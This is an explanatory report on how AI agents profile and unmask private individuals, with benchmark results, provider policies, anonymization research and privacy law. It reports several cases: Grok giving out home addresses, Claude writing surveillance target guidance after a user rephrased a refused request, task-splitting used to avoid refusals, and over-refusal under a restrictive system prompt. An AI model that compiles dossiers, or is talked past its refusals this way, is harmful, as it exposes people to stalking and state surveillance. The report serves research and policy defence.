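Checking the facts in a profile may not catch the most serious kind of error, which is profiling the wrong person. If the face search confuses a burglar with an innocent man who looks like him, the assistant can still correctly find the innocent man's employer, address and brother. An officer who checks these facts will find them all true, which may make the profile more convincing. The officer also needs evidence that the man in the profile is the man in the photograph, which accurate details about his job cannot provide.

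In December 2025 the news site Futurism reported that it had given Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, the names of 33 private individuals and asked for their addresses. Grok returned a current home address for ten of them and an outdated one for another seven. Other leading chatbots declined when Futurism tried them.

The reporters typed only a name, and Grok did the searching. Many such addresses are also on people-finder sites, so the chatbot mainly saved a few minutes of work and perhaps a fee. That could still matter if an angry person would otherwise have given up the search. The seven outdated addresses could have sent such a person to the home of someone unconnected to the dispute. Because this was a test by journalists, it shows what the chatbot would do but not that a stalker had used it.

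### Demonstrations by security firms

Security firms have also built profiling tools to show what criminals could do. Trend Micro's LinkedIn tool, which took about a day to build, interprets each photograph together with the post it came from. It uses job titles to work out who reports to whom. It also guesses e-mail addresses by finding the format a company uses, so an attacker wouldn't need a leaked address list. The researchers then used an AI coding assistant to create, in less than three minutes, a website for a fictional security product that matched the targets' interests.

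The demonstration shows that these steps work together. Trend Micro doesn't report sending the messages to unsuspecting employees or measuring how many profiles were correct. It also chose company leaders with active LinkedIn accounts, who are easier to profile than most people.

WeLiveSecurity's *AI-powered OSINT*, an article from the security firm ESET, argues without offering measurements that AI has largely removed the research bottleneck and that everyone could now be a target for fraud. This is plausible for scams that need only an employer's name and a recent holiday, but the earlier calculations suggest that many people still aren't worth the cost of a full dossier.

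### Old breaches joined to public data

None of the misuse reports described here shows an agent combining old breach records with public data about the same people. The table lists the types of data in the closest cases.

| Case | Breached or stolen records | Public data | What did the matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles from infostealer logs | Yes | None reported | Little matching needed, since each log came from one computer |
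| fafsearch | Yes, from several breaches | None reported | Software written with Claude's help |
| French breach search service | Yes, from several breaches | None reported | Software, with Claude's part unclear |
| Iran-linked profiles of people in Israel and the diaspora | None reported | Yes | An automated tool that used Claude |
| Clearview's prototype | None reported | Yes | An AI assistant, after a face search |
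| Grok's home addresses | None reported | Yes | The chatbot |

The closest case is fafsearch, which combined breached records with newly stolen ones. Paleka and colleagues built an agent that could search breach services as well as the open web, but the people it profiled had agreed to take part.

Criminals may be doing this without appearing in any report. Someone can look up a phone number in a leak, then give an agent the resulting name and town. The AI company would see only an ordinary question about a named person. A criminal could also run an open model on a private computer, where no company would see anything. The gap in the reports is therefore weak evidence that the practice is rare. Given that gap, though, claims about agents exploiting old breaches on a large scale currently rest on experiments and reasoning about costs.

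### From published cases to real ones

The number of published cases also reveals little about how common misuse is. For one AI company, the relationship is roughly

published cases = N × m × d × p

Here N is the number of real operations, m is the share that use the company's models, d is the share of those it detects, and p is the share of detected cases it publishes. Suppose a company publishes six cases. If m is 30%, d is 10% and p is 20%, there were 1,000 operations. If m is 60%, d is 50% and p is one third, there were 60. Nobody outside the company knows d or p, and the company can't measure d directly because it doesn't know what it missed.

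Anthropic says it chose its 2026 cases because they were the most notable and novel, not the most typical. A company also has reasons to publicise operations it stopped and to leave out details that would help criminals or embarrass it, so its admissions of failure are more credible. In one such case, Claude refused to produce a report for Chinese security officials but, after the user rephrased the request, wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

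One of the few available counts comes from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of Anthropic's data, *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. Of 832 banned accounts, 67.3% had used AI to write malware. The figure covers only accounts Anthropic caught, so it can't show what share of criminals use AI for malware, let alone for profiling. Profiling is also harder to recognise than malware, since a request for someone's current address could come from a stalker or from an old friend who wants to send a card. OpenAI acknowledges a similar "gray zone", in which the same request may be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

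Even when a company detects an operation, it mostly sees what the user typed. One of the Iranian units claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, but it depends on government funding and so has reason to exaggerate. Company reports can also understate harm, because a company may see someone compile a profile and never learn that the person used it to threaten a dissident's family.

Victims can rarely say how they were found. A woman whose former partner turns up at her new flat may never find out whether he used an agent or a lookup bot, or asked a mutual friend. The police could learn more from his phone and chatbot account, but they have little reason to investigate how he found the address if they can already prove he was at her door.

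## Tests of model safeguards and of anonymized text

The AI companies that reported these misuse cases mostly acted after someone had started profiling people. A model that refused at the outset would prevent more harm, but refusing reliably is difficult because aggregation consists of ordinary tasks, and a harmful request can look exactly like a harmless one.

### Ordinary steps and unknown motives

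To find out who is behind the forum account quietheron, an agent summarises some of the account's posts, searches the web and compares the results with its summary. Students, librarians and recruiters ask for these same steps every day. Splitting a forbidden task into such steps makes a model less likely to refuse, because each step alone gives it little reason to.

Even the whole request doesn't show who is asking or why. Suppose Marta Lind posts as quietheron, and three people ask an agent for the account holder's real name: a former partner she is avoiding, a journalist to whom she sent a tip about the planning office, and Marta herself, who wants to know whether strangers can identify her. All three can type the same sentence, and the former partner can claim to be Marta.

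A provider could ask users to prove that they control an account before the agent checks their exposure. Marta, for example, could post a code on the forum from her account. That would work for people auditing themselves, but journalists and fraud investigators couldn't pass such a test, because the people they investigate have no reason to cooperate. The provider would have to turn away all journalists and investigators or decide which of them to trust.

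### How often models refused

In the InferLink benchmark, Ko and colleagues counted a refusal when an agent explicitly declined to link two records on safety grounds. They saw none during ordinary analysis, even when the agent identified someone. Refusals were also rare when the user asked for a link. The table shows the number of refusals in each set of 60 cases.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
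|---|---|---|---|
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Find a particular person | 6 | 7 | 0 |

In total, the models refused in 19 of 360 cases, or about 5%. GPT-5 and o4-mini refused more often when the user named a target, as one would hope. Claude refused only when the user named no one, but four cases are too few to rule out chance.

In the 20 cases that mixed personal traits with places and times, Claude found the overlapping person every time but also refused once. Ko and colleagues counted a link if the agent made it at any point in the conversation, so Claude probably refused only after giving the answer in an earlier turn.

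The experiment on the Anthropic interviews gives only a rough idea of how often agents refuse. Lermen and colleagues gave their agent the whole task at once, and they counted its refusals together with cases in which it couldn't decide on a name. The two made up 22 of the 33 transcripts, so the refusal rate could be anything from zero to two thirds.

In real use, whether a model refuses has depended heavily on how the request is worded, as the Iranian units' mixed results with Claude showed. Futurism's reporters asked for home addresses outright, and some chatbots refused. A stalker who says he is organising a school reunion might get further with those same chatbots.

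### A prompt that forbids linking

Ko and colleagues also tested whether instructions could stop the linking. They used a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message, to warn the agent that it might receive one dataset with real identities and another without. They told the agent not to match people using details that the two datasets shared, to refuse requests to identify a specific person, and to offer statistics about groups instead.

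They ran the benchmark again with this prompt and changed nothing else. Each figure below is an average over 60 cases.

| Request | Model | Linkage without prompt | Linkage with prompt | Usefulness without prompt | Usefulness with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 82% | 75% |
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 77% |
| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 97% | 92% |
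| Find anyone who is in both tables | o4-mini | 48% | 7% | 73% | 63% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | GPT-5 | 85% | 0% | 85% | 79% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | Claude 4.5 | 92% | 7% | 98% | 82% |
| Find a particular person | o4-mini | 72% | 20% | 77% | 60% |
| Find a particular person | GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 87% | 82% |
| Find a particular person | Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 99% | 45% |

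Linkage is the share of cases in which the agent identified the one person in both tables. Usefulness measures how much of the task the agent completed, not the quality of the result.

The prompt worked well against linking, especially with the two stronger models. Its most striking drawback was that Claude's usefulness fell by more than half, as the last row shows. Ko and colleagues describe this as over-refusal that also damaged legitimate analysis. But in those cases the user had asked the agent to find a named customer in anonymous records, which the prompt told it to refuse, so some of the lost usefulness came from refusals the safeguard was meant to produce.

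In the same situation, GPT-5 found the named person in only one of the 60 cases but still scored 82% for usefulness. The score must include credit for something other than the link, perhaps a written report or the group statistics recommended in the prompt. A user who wanted only the customer's reviews would have found GPT-5's answer about as useless as Claude's.

The results for ordinary analysis are a better guide to how much the prompt hinders honest users, because the users in those tests hadn't asked to identify anyone. With Claude, the prompt prevented 42 links in 60 cases and reduced usefulness by the equivalent of about three completed tasks. With GPT-5, it prevented only eight links and reduced usefulness by the equivalent of six tasks. A company that uses Claude 4.5 to analyse customer data would gain a lot from such a prompt. The gain is less clear with GPT-5, which seldom linked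 people even without the prompt.

An agent that makes no links in 60 test cases could still make them in up to about 5% of all cases. At that rate, a company that runs 1,000 such analyses a week could get up to 50 reports a week that unmask somebody.

The prompt was also more likely to work in this test than elsewhere, because it described the exact situation the agent was about to face, with one named table and one anonymous one. On the open web, nobody labels a gardening forum as anonymous data. Whoever deploys the agent also chooses the system prompt. An employer can add a prompt to prevent accidental links, but someone who wants to unmask quietheron will leave it out. To stop that person, the provider would have to block the request or train the model to refuse it.

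### What the providers forbid

Providers also set rules for their users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". They ban facial recognition databases built without the subjects' consent, and classifying people by their behaviour or traits, including inferring sensitive attributes.

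The words "private or sensitive" leave it unclear how far the rule covers aggregation. Marta's race result and a planning decision about a greenhouse are neither private nor sensitive. OpenAI could reasonably treat her address as private once an agent has connected it to quietheron, but the policy doesn't define "private". Read literally, the requirement for authorization would also stop a journalist from compiling private information about a corrupt official, who is unlikely to authorize it.

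Anthropic's general policy of 12 November 2026 forbids users to violate privacy rights "as defined by applicable privacy laws", according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry in a third-party archive of company terms. The company's guidance on agents is more specific. A December 2025 version of *Using agents according to our usage policy* forbids using agents to track people's online activity or movements without notice or consent, or to compile profiles based on protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or "personal circumstances". The last phrase is broad enough to cover most of what was in the volunteers' dossiers, such as their relationships and missing relatives.

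Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans content that tracks or monitors people without their consent, and the use of personal data without legally required consent. A dossier ordered once and never updated may not count as tracking, in which case the policy would ban it only if the law where the user lives requires consent.

Governments can get different terms. National security, law enforcement and intelligence uses need OpenAI's approval, and the company can grant individual partners exceptions from other rules, though its principles restrict mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company adapt its restrictions by contract to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Such exceptions may be reasonable for police looking for a missing child, but they also mean that the companies' ordinary rules give less protection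 against the actors that Paleka and colleagues worry about most.

A usage policy mainly gives the company grounds to close an account if the company notices a violation. It doesn't stop a model from answering.

### Testing for profiling before release

Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a priority form of misuse, 爱范儿 reports. They propose that companies test for it before releasing a model, as they do for cyberattacks. Ko and colleagues criticize existing privacy tests for agents for checking what information an agent accesses or discloses but not whose identity it can work out. An agent could pass such a test by never repeating a name from a confidential file and still be very good at finding out who quietheron is.

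A useful test would have to measure both what a model can find and which requests it refuses. Measuring only ability would not assess the safeguards. A model that refused every question about a person would get a perfect score on a test that measured only refusals, but people could not use it to check their own exposure.

Finding suitable people is likely to be a bigger obstacle to testing than money. Generating 140 dossiers at $100 each costs about $14,000, and Lermen and colleagues spent less than $2,000 on their open-web experiments. A company can test hacking skills on its own computers, but a realistic profiling test needs people who consent, and it exposes their relatives too. Using invented people avoids this problem, but they have no traces on the real web, so they are better suited to testing an agent's willingness to link records than its ability to search.

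Independent researchers could do some of this work, but OpenAI's policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing". Read literally, the ban could cover a university team testing how readily OpenAI's models profile volunteers. A company that wanted outside evidence could make an explicit exception for experiments with consenting subjects.

A bad result wouldn't show the company how to fix the model. The model uses the same skills to find a volunteer's address as it does to find a scientific paper or a long-lost cousin, so removing them would make it worse at research in general. The company could still train the model to refuse more often, monitor its use more closely or restrict access to it.

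According to 爱范儿, 42% of the volunteers in the dossier study thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help. The volunteers had recently seen what an agent could find out about them, so their answers may not match those of the general public. The answers also don't separate profiling oneself from profiling others, which is probably the most important distinction, since the same person may want an assistant to help with their own profile but refuse to profile anyone else.

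### Watching accounts

A provider that can't judge a single request may learn more from what an account does over weeks. Google uses automated systems and human review to look for misuse, including privacy violations, according to its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. OpenAI also monitors use and lets people appeal if they think it has made a mistake. Anthropic says it used what it learned from the operations in its September 2026 report to strengthen its safeguards, and that it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

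None of the misuse in that report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, except for one case of copying a model's abilities. The surveillance operators used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so safeguards that covered only a company's most powerful model would have missed them. People may also have misused Fable without Anthropic noticing.

False alarms are a serious problem when most users are innocent. Suppose a system receives 100,000 requests for information about named individuals, and 200 of those requests are meant to cause harm. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 180 harmful requests and 4,990 innocent ones, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, finding one harmful request would take almost two and a half hours on average.

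Patterns of use can help identify misuse, since an account that asks for the addresses of 300 strangers looks very different from one that looks up a single landlord. Monitoring should therefore catch mass collection of addresses more easily than a stalker, who may need only one search. Monitoring is also likely to be too late for the stalker's victim, because an agent like the one Chen and colleagues built can finish a profile in ten minutes, and banning the account the next morning doesn't delete it. Working without a break, one such agent could profile 144 people in 24 hours.

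Better monitoring also means keeping and examining more of what users write. Those records are themselves exposed data if somebody steals them.

### Models that nobody monitors

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. The developer then sees no requests and has no account to close. The user can leave out protective prompts and train the model further to refuse less.

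Open models are already capable enough to be a concern. The open model Kimi K3 correctly named about four in ten of the people in Wen and Li's artificial interviews when it could search the web. In the romance-scam experiment, medium-sized open models didn't refuse. Stricter rules at the large companies would still deter people who lack the hardware or patience to run a model themselves, probably including many angry former partners. The rules would do much less to deter a government or an organised criminal group.

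Researchers have tried not to make imitation easier. Lermen and colleagues didn't publish their agent or its exact prompts, and 爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues also withheld theirs. This probably won't delay imitators for long. Lermen and colleagues write that the ability "comes for free", because they simply gave a leading agent a summary of someone's profile and asked who the person was.

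A private model still has to get its information from sources such as search engines, people-finder sites and forums, which can see its queries even if no AI company can. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*, an article on the work by Lermen and colleagues, warns that effective countermeasures are hard to find, but says that restricting access to user data and detecting automated scraping could make attacks harder. Both measures apply whichever model the attacker uses.

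### Rewriting text before publication

People can also remove the clues before an agent reads them. The most common tools mask names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items, so they would miss the Melbourne driver's hook turn.

In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) used language models to remove such clues. One model reads a text and tries to infer the writer's age, location, job and other traits. A second model rewrites the passages that revealed them, and the process repeats. For the driver, the second model might change "hook turn" to "turn". In tests with 13 models on real and synthetic online comments, this method protected the writers better than commercial tools did and left the text more useful. In a separate study, 50 people also preferred the rewritten versions.

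The method removes the clues that one particular model detects. A stronger model may detect others, and people can run later models on a text that has already been published. The tests also measured whether a model could infer personal traits, not whether an agent could find the writer's name.

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) assumed that an attacker knows a few harmless facts about a person and uses them to find that person's record in a sanitized dataset. They then measured how much of the remaining information the record revealed. A commercial Microsoft tool for removing personal identifiers failed to protect 74% of the information in a collection of medical exam questions. Differential privacy reduced the leakage but made the text much less useful.

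The 74% result shows that a tool that looks for identifiers leaves most of the sensitive content in place for anyone who can work out whose record it is. The tool had little to remove because exam questions describe symptoms and habits and contain few names. The result doesn't mean that an attacker could name three quarters of the patients.

Experiments with agents in 2026 support this conclusion about masking. Ko and colleagues' agent named one person from the masked ChatGPT conversations, even though a model had checked that no direct identifiers remained. The masking may have been enough for most of the other conversations. The 67% recall for Hacker News users is a poor measure of what anonymization can achieve, because Lermen and colleagues deliberately left in clues like those a real pseudonymous user would leave.

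Removing more clues usually makes a text less useful. Suppose Marta, who is a veterinary nurse, answers an anonymous survey on workplace safety:

- Her original answer is "I'm the only night nurse at the animal hospital in Ostrey, and the gas alarm has been broken since March."
- A masking tool changes "Ostrey" to "a town". Marta's manager, who knows about the alarm, can still tell who wrote it.
- A more thorough rewrite is "Someone who works with animals reports faulty safety equipment." The manager can't identify her from this, but a safety inspector no longer knows which building to visit or what to repair.

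The details that make Marta's answer useful also expose her. If the inspector and the manager read the same text, any wording that identifies the hospital and the fault to the inspector also identifies them to the manager. The survey's organisers could protect Marta by sending the original to the inspector in confidence and publishing only the vague version.

Lermen and colleagues point out that the only generally effective way to protect tables of supposedly anonymous data has been not to release them. They think free text deserves similar caution, but recognise that it is what makes online communities valuable. A forum can't restrict its posts to one trusted reader, because its members need to read them.

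Rewriting is also harder for someone who posts often, because small clues add up. If each rewritten post still revealed two bits of information and the clues were independent, 17 posts would reveal 34 bits, slightly more than needed to identify one person among everyone alive. A tool that checked each post separately might approve all 17. To detect the combined risk, it would have to read everything else Marta had written, including posts from the accounts she wants to keep separate. She would be safer running such a tool on her own computer, since a company offering it online would need a list of all her pseudonyms.

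## What the law covers and where it stops

A model's refusal or a careful rewrite protects people only when somebody chooses to use it. Laws can also bind people who wouldn't choose to use such protections, but most privacy law deals with single records and the organisations that hold them, so it is poorly suited to a dossier assembled from public pages. Cases about aggregation tend to depend on whether a collection of public facts can be private, whether data without names still counts as personal, and who must follow the rules.

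### Can a collection of public facts be private?

In the 1989 *Reporters Committee* case, about the FBI's file on one man's arrests, the U.S. Supreme Court held that compiling scattered public records can invade a person's privacy. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold law enforcement records if their release would unjustifiably invade someone's privacy. The Court ruled that a private citizen's compiled criminal record generally qualifies, because the Act exists to show what the government is doing, and one man's arrests show little about that. But the ruling only lets an agency withhold a file it already has, and doesn't stop anyone from using an AI agent to compile the same file from the courts' websites.

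Europe's best-known case, *Google Spain* (2014), began with two short notices that a Spanish newspaper printed in 1998 about the auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The EU's Court of Justice held that people can require a search engine to remove such links from the results for their name, even if the pages are accurate and lawful. It reasoned that a name search gives anyone a structured overview of a person's life that would otherwise be very hard to put together. The right is weaker for people in public life.

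Delisting applies only to searches for a person's name. The newspaper's page stays online, and an agent can still find it by searching for the auction. Delisting also wouldn't help Marta Lind with the planning register, which never contained her name.

American courts have gone furthest in cases about police tracking. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. The majority ruled against the police because attaching the device was a trespass, but five justices also accepted that long-term tracking invades privacy even on public roads. Justice Alito explained that such tracking used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this reasoning to phone companies' location records and held that obtaining seven days of them was a search, which normally requires a warrant.

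The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned location data from a much shorter period. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google first supplied nameless records for phones within 150 metres of the bank, then about two hours of movements for a shorter list of phones, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. On 29 June the Court held that this was a search too. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

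The ruling's immediate effect may be small. The Court left open whether the warrant was valid, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the evidence against Chatrie will remain admissible because the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Google now keeps this location history on users' phones, where a geofence warrant can't reach it. But many other apps still send location data to company servers.

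*Chatrie* also avoids the main difficulty with the mosaic theory, the legal doctrine that many small observations can together amount to a search even if no single one does. Judges who apply the doctrine have to decide how many observations are too many. The U.S. Supreme Court instead protected location records from the first minute, pointing out that under a six-hour limit, an officer might request the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30.

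That solution is hard to apply to a dossier. A court is unlikely to hold that an officer searches Marta by reading one public forum post, so it would have to decide how many posts, race results and registers amount to a search. Lower courts already disagree about simpler cases. In 2018 a federal court in Wisconsin found that a fixed camera aimed at a man's back yard gave no aggregate view of his life. In 2019 a court in Massachusetts decided that a camera outside a home did give such a view, but an appeals court later reversed that decision.

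Alito's argument about cost would apply well to an agent that writes a dossier for $100. But the location records in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* were never public, and the police demanded them from a company. Neither case decided whether police need a warrant to read the open web with an agent or to buy a file from a data broker. Paleka and colleagues warn that AI gives governments power "without legal limits", and American constitutional law currently sets few limits on dossiers made from public sources.

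### The mosaic argument for secrecy

Governments used the mosaic argument to keep information secret long before it protected anyone against the state. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted the argument when it restrained a former CIA employee from publishing a book. Agencies had begun using it to refuse requests for records by 1985, when the Supreme Court gave the CIA wide discretion to judge mosaic risks itself.

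The mosaic argument is hard to refute because almost any record might reveal something sensitive when combined with others, and a judge who hasn't seen those other records can't rule that out. David Pozen found in 2005 that only one court on record had rejected an agency's mosaic defence in a freedom-of-information case in more than thirty years. US officials also used the argument to justify holding and questioning people they didn't suspect of terrorism, in case one of them knew a useful detail.

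AI agents make the argument for withholding individually harmless records more plausible and easier to abuse. A council that wants to hide its dealings with a builder could refuse to release any planning decisions by claiming that an agent might link them to householders. A court could test that claim by requiring the council to say which other records an agent would combine with the decisions and what that would reveal. The council might be able to justify withholding street addresses, but it would struggle to justify withholding the builder's name.

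### When data without names is still personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't generally exempt public facts, so Marta's race result is personal data even though the organiser published it. Data without a name is harder to classify. The GDPR covers it if someone could identify the person by means "reasonably likely" to be used. Anyone applying this test must consider how much time and money identification would take, the technology available when they use the data, and how technology is developing. Whoever holds personal data needs a lawful ground for using it and must usually tell the people concerned, but these duties don't apply to anonymous data.

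Under EU law, clues from several sources count together in determining whether a person is identifiable. In 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office published a press release about a scientist it accused of grant fraud. The release didn't name her, but it mentioned her nationality, the size of the grant and the fact that her father worked at the same university. The General Court ruled that these details weren't personal data. In *OC v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice found that ruling mistaken after considering whether readers could identify her by combining the release with information on the internet.

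In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, explaining how the law applies when one organisation can identify the people behind data and another can't. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), gives the background. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the Board could match the codes to people. Several commenters complained that the Board hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

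The Court held that an opinion always relates to the person who expresses it, and that coded data isn't automatically personal data for everyone. Deloitte might therefore have held anonymous data while the Board held personal data. That didn't excuse the Board from informing people, because its duty depended on whether it could itself identify them when it collected their comments.

According to the full judgment, reproduced by Lexploria, a means of identification isn't reasonably likely to be used if identification is prohibited by law or impossible in practice, for example because it would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour. The Court added that if an organisation passes data to others who could reasonably identify people, for instance by checking it against other data, the data is personal for the purposes of that transfer.

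### How a cheaper agent changes the answer

Suppose a charity wants to publish 1,000 interviews with people who care for a sick relative, after removing the names. An investigator who charges $284 per interview would charge $284,000 to try to identify all the interviewees. If 5% of the attempts succeed, each identification costs $5,680. An AI agent with the same success rate that costs $4 per interview would cost $4,000 in total, or $80 per identification.

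A judge could easily find $5,680 disproportionate but not $80, even though the interviews are the same in both cases. The Court of Justice hasn't set a price limit, and a low price doesn't by itself make the risk of identification significant. If the agent searched all 1,000 interviews for $4,000 and identified nobody, the risk would still be insignificant.

At a 5% success rate, the agent can identify 50 of the 1,000 interviewees, so the charity holds personal data about 50 people and doesn't know which 50. It could find out by running the agent itself, but that would mean identifying the people it promised to protect. It is safer to treat all 1,000 interviews as personal data, which may mean showing them only to researchers who sign an agreement.

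Such an agreement gives a firm like Deloitte a strong reason to comply, because it could lose its reputation and its contract, but it does not restrain an anonymous reader of a public file. For the same reason, the part of the test that deals with illegal identification works poorly for open publication. A stalker may well try to identify a carer even if doing so is against the law.

Whether data is personal can also change over time. Storing data counts as using it under the GDPR, so interviews that were anonymous in 2020 can become personal data in 2026 even if nobody touches them on the charity's server.

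### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, the Commission presented the change partly as a way to take account of the Court's rulings on coded data. Under the proposal, information wouldn't be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify anyone from it by means the organisation was reasonably likely to use. It also wouldn't become personal for that organisation just because a later recipient could identify someone.

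The second part would have gone beyond *EDPS v SRB*. A charity with no wish or ability to identify its carers could have argued that the interviews weren't personal data in its hands, even as it published them to the world, where many people have agents. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the new definition in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026, saying it would narrow the law too much. Lexgo describes the opinion as drawing a red line. Supporters of reform, by contrast, think the law is too broad. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators have already turned the GDPR into a "law of everything".

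National governments sided with the regulators. In October they agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for coded data, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The current test still applies because final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament settles its position.

Even if the Commission's version became law, cheap agents would weaken it over time, because the definition depends on organisations differing in what they can find out. Deloitte lacked the Board's list of names, but any company can now pay for an agent, and that list matters less as agents become able to work out more from the text itself.

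### Health records in the United States

The US privacy rule for health records, issued under a 1996 law known as HIPAA, offers two ways to de-identify records. One is to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and full dates. A hospital may keep the year, and it may keep the first three digits of the ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. This works well for tables, because Golle estimates that hardly anyone is unique in a table that gives only the year of birth.

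The list works less well for doctors' notes. It ends with a general ban on unique characteristics, and the hospital must not actually know that the remaining details could identify the patient. But under official guidance from 2012, knowing about re-identification studies doesn't count as such knowledge. A hospital could therefore read all the experiments with agents and still properly use the list. The European test, by contrast, automatically takes account of new technology.

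The other American method is closer to the European one. An expert has to conclude that the risk of identification is "very small", considering what other information the expected recipient could reasonably obtain. An expert who approved the release of clinical notes in 2020 might well refuse today, and some experts put an expiry date on their approvals. Neither method covers what patients write themselves, such as a post by Marta on the gardening forum describing an illness, because HIPAA binds only healthcare providers, insurers, data clearing houses and their contractors.

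### The person who builds the profile

The GDPR exempts individuals who use data for purely personal or household purposes, such as keeping an address book. The Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it ruled against a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a website, mentioning that one had hurt her foot, because anyone on the internet could read the site. In 2014 it held that a Czech homeowner's security camera fell outside the exemption because it filmed the street.

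The law is less clear about someone who has an agent compile a dossier on a former partner and keeps it on a laptop. The dossier is for personal use, but investigating another person's life is hard to call a household activity. Even if the GDPR applies, the victim would first have to learn that the dossier exists.

Criminal law is more useful here, but it usually depends on what the profiler intends or does. Since 2024 the Netherlands has punished doxxing with up to two years in prison. The offence covers obtaining someone's personal details in order to intimidate them, even before the details appear online. Germany's 2021 law covers only spreading such details in a way that could put the person in danger. The US federal stalking law requires at least two acts and an intent to harm, harass or intimidate someone, or to place them under surveillance for one of those purposes. A separate federal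 law bans publishing the home addresses of certain officials, jurors and witnesses in order to threaten them, but it doesn't cover most people.

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence, which can lead to a fine, to knowingly re-identify data without the consent of the organisation that removed the names. It allows defences for journalism and for researchers who test whether the anonymization works and report what they find, within 72 hours if possible. The offence wouldn't protect Marta, because she chose the pseudonym quietheron herself and no organisation removed her name.

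In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires companies that sell reports for hiring decisions to take care that the reports are accurate, and it lets candidates dispute mistakes. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle charges that it had sold profiles to recruiters without following these rules. A firm that sells agent-written dossiers for hiring would probably have to follow them too. A recruiter who runs the agent privately may not have to, since the Act mainly covers reports that somebody else supplies.

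The Privacy Act of 1974 also limits the files federal agencies keep. It bars them from recording how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, such as free speech. The ban seems to rule out only some of the dossiers on critics that Paleka and colleagues fear, because it has an exception for authorised law enforcement work and doesn't cover state police or protect other foreigners.

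### Sites that expose data and companies that scrape it

The GDPR requires companies to build privacy into their services and not to expose personal data to an unlimited audience by default. Ireland's fine over the Facebook scrape was based on these requirements and came to about 50 cents per person affected. Private claims could cost more. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that losing control of one's data in the scrape was harm in itself and suggested compensation of around €100. If all of the roughly six million affected Germans had won that amount, Facebook would have owed about €600 million, but most people never sue over €100.

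European regulators have also punished a company for collecting data. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 over its database of faces, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million because Clearview hadn't shown that it had complied. The company has no office in the EU, so the fines are hard to collect. A fine also does little for the people in the photographs if the database stays in use.

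Scrapers of public pages face less risk in the United States. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that collecting public profiles probably didn't violate the federal law against hacking. But hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, so LinkedIn still won, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. A site can enforce its terms against a company that has agreed to them, but enforcing them is harder when an agent reads a page without logging in.

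Clearview's biggest defeat in the United States came under an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting face scans. In 2022, Clearview settled a case there by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the country. No comparable law stops a company from compiling written facts into a dossier.

### Data brokers

California's Delete Act of 2023 lets residents send a single deletion request to all of the more than 500 data brokers registered with the state. The official platform for these requests opened in January 2026, and since August brokers have had to check it for new requests at least every 45 days. A broker that ignores a request owes $200 for each day of delay, so ignoring requests from 1,000 people for 30 days could cost $6 million.

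Early penalties were much smaller. In 2025 the state's privacy agency sought $46,000 from National Public Data, a broker that had registered 230 days late and lost a huge file of Social Security numbers to thieves. The agency also made Background Alert, which sold profiles inferred from public records, agree to close until 2028 or pay $50,000.

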